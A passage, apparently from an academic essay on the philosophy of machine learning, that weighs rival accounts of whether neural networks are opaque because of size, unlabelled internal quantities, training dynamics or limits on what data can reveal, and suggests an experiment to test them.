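Better definitions would settle only part of the dispute over whether neural networks are opaque in a new way. The dispute arises partly because Boge and Søgaard each compare networks with something different, while Müller contrasts machine learning with other ways of using data. But Boge and Søgaard also disagree on the substantive question of whether a model becomes harder to understand because nobody gave its internal quantities a meaning. Boge's account suggests that it does. Søgaard denies that this is enough to make a model opaque, and attributes opacity to size.

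Researchers could test this by giving people two models of the same size that make the same predictions, one with labelled internal quantities and one without, and asking how each would respond to new inputs. Søgaard's own examples are small models, for which labels may matter least. Good organisation may matter more than size or labels, since GPT-6 Astra's Breakout network is readable despite being large and unlabelled.

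There is also a real disagreement about whether some opacity is permanent, but people who think it is may be making different claims. Herrera and colleagues are concerned with the complexity of models, Stein and Raidl with the dynamics of training, and Müller with what future analysts could extract from data. Evidence against one claim may not count against the others. If researchers learned to read a large network as easily as a decision tree, that would count against Herrera and colleagues' claim, at least for that network. The researchers might still be unable to predict what the next training run would produce, or to tell Anna what someone could one day learn from her records.
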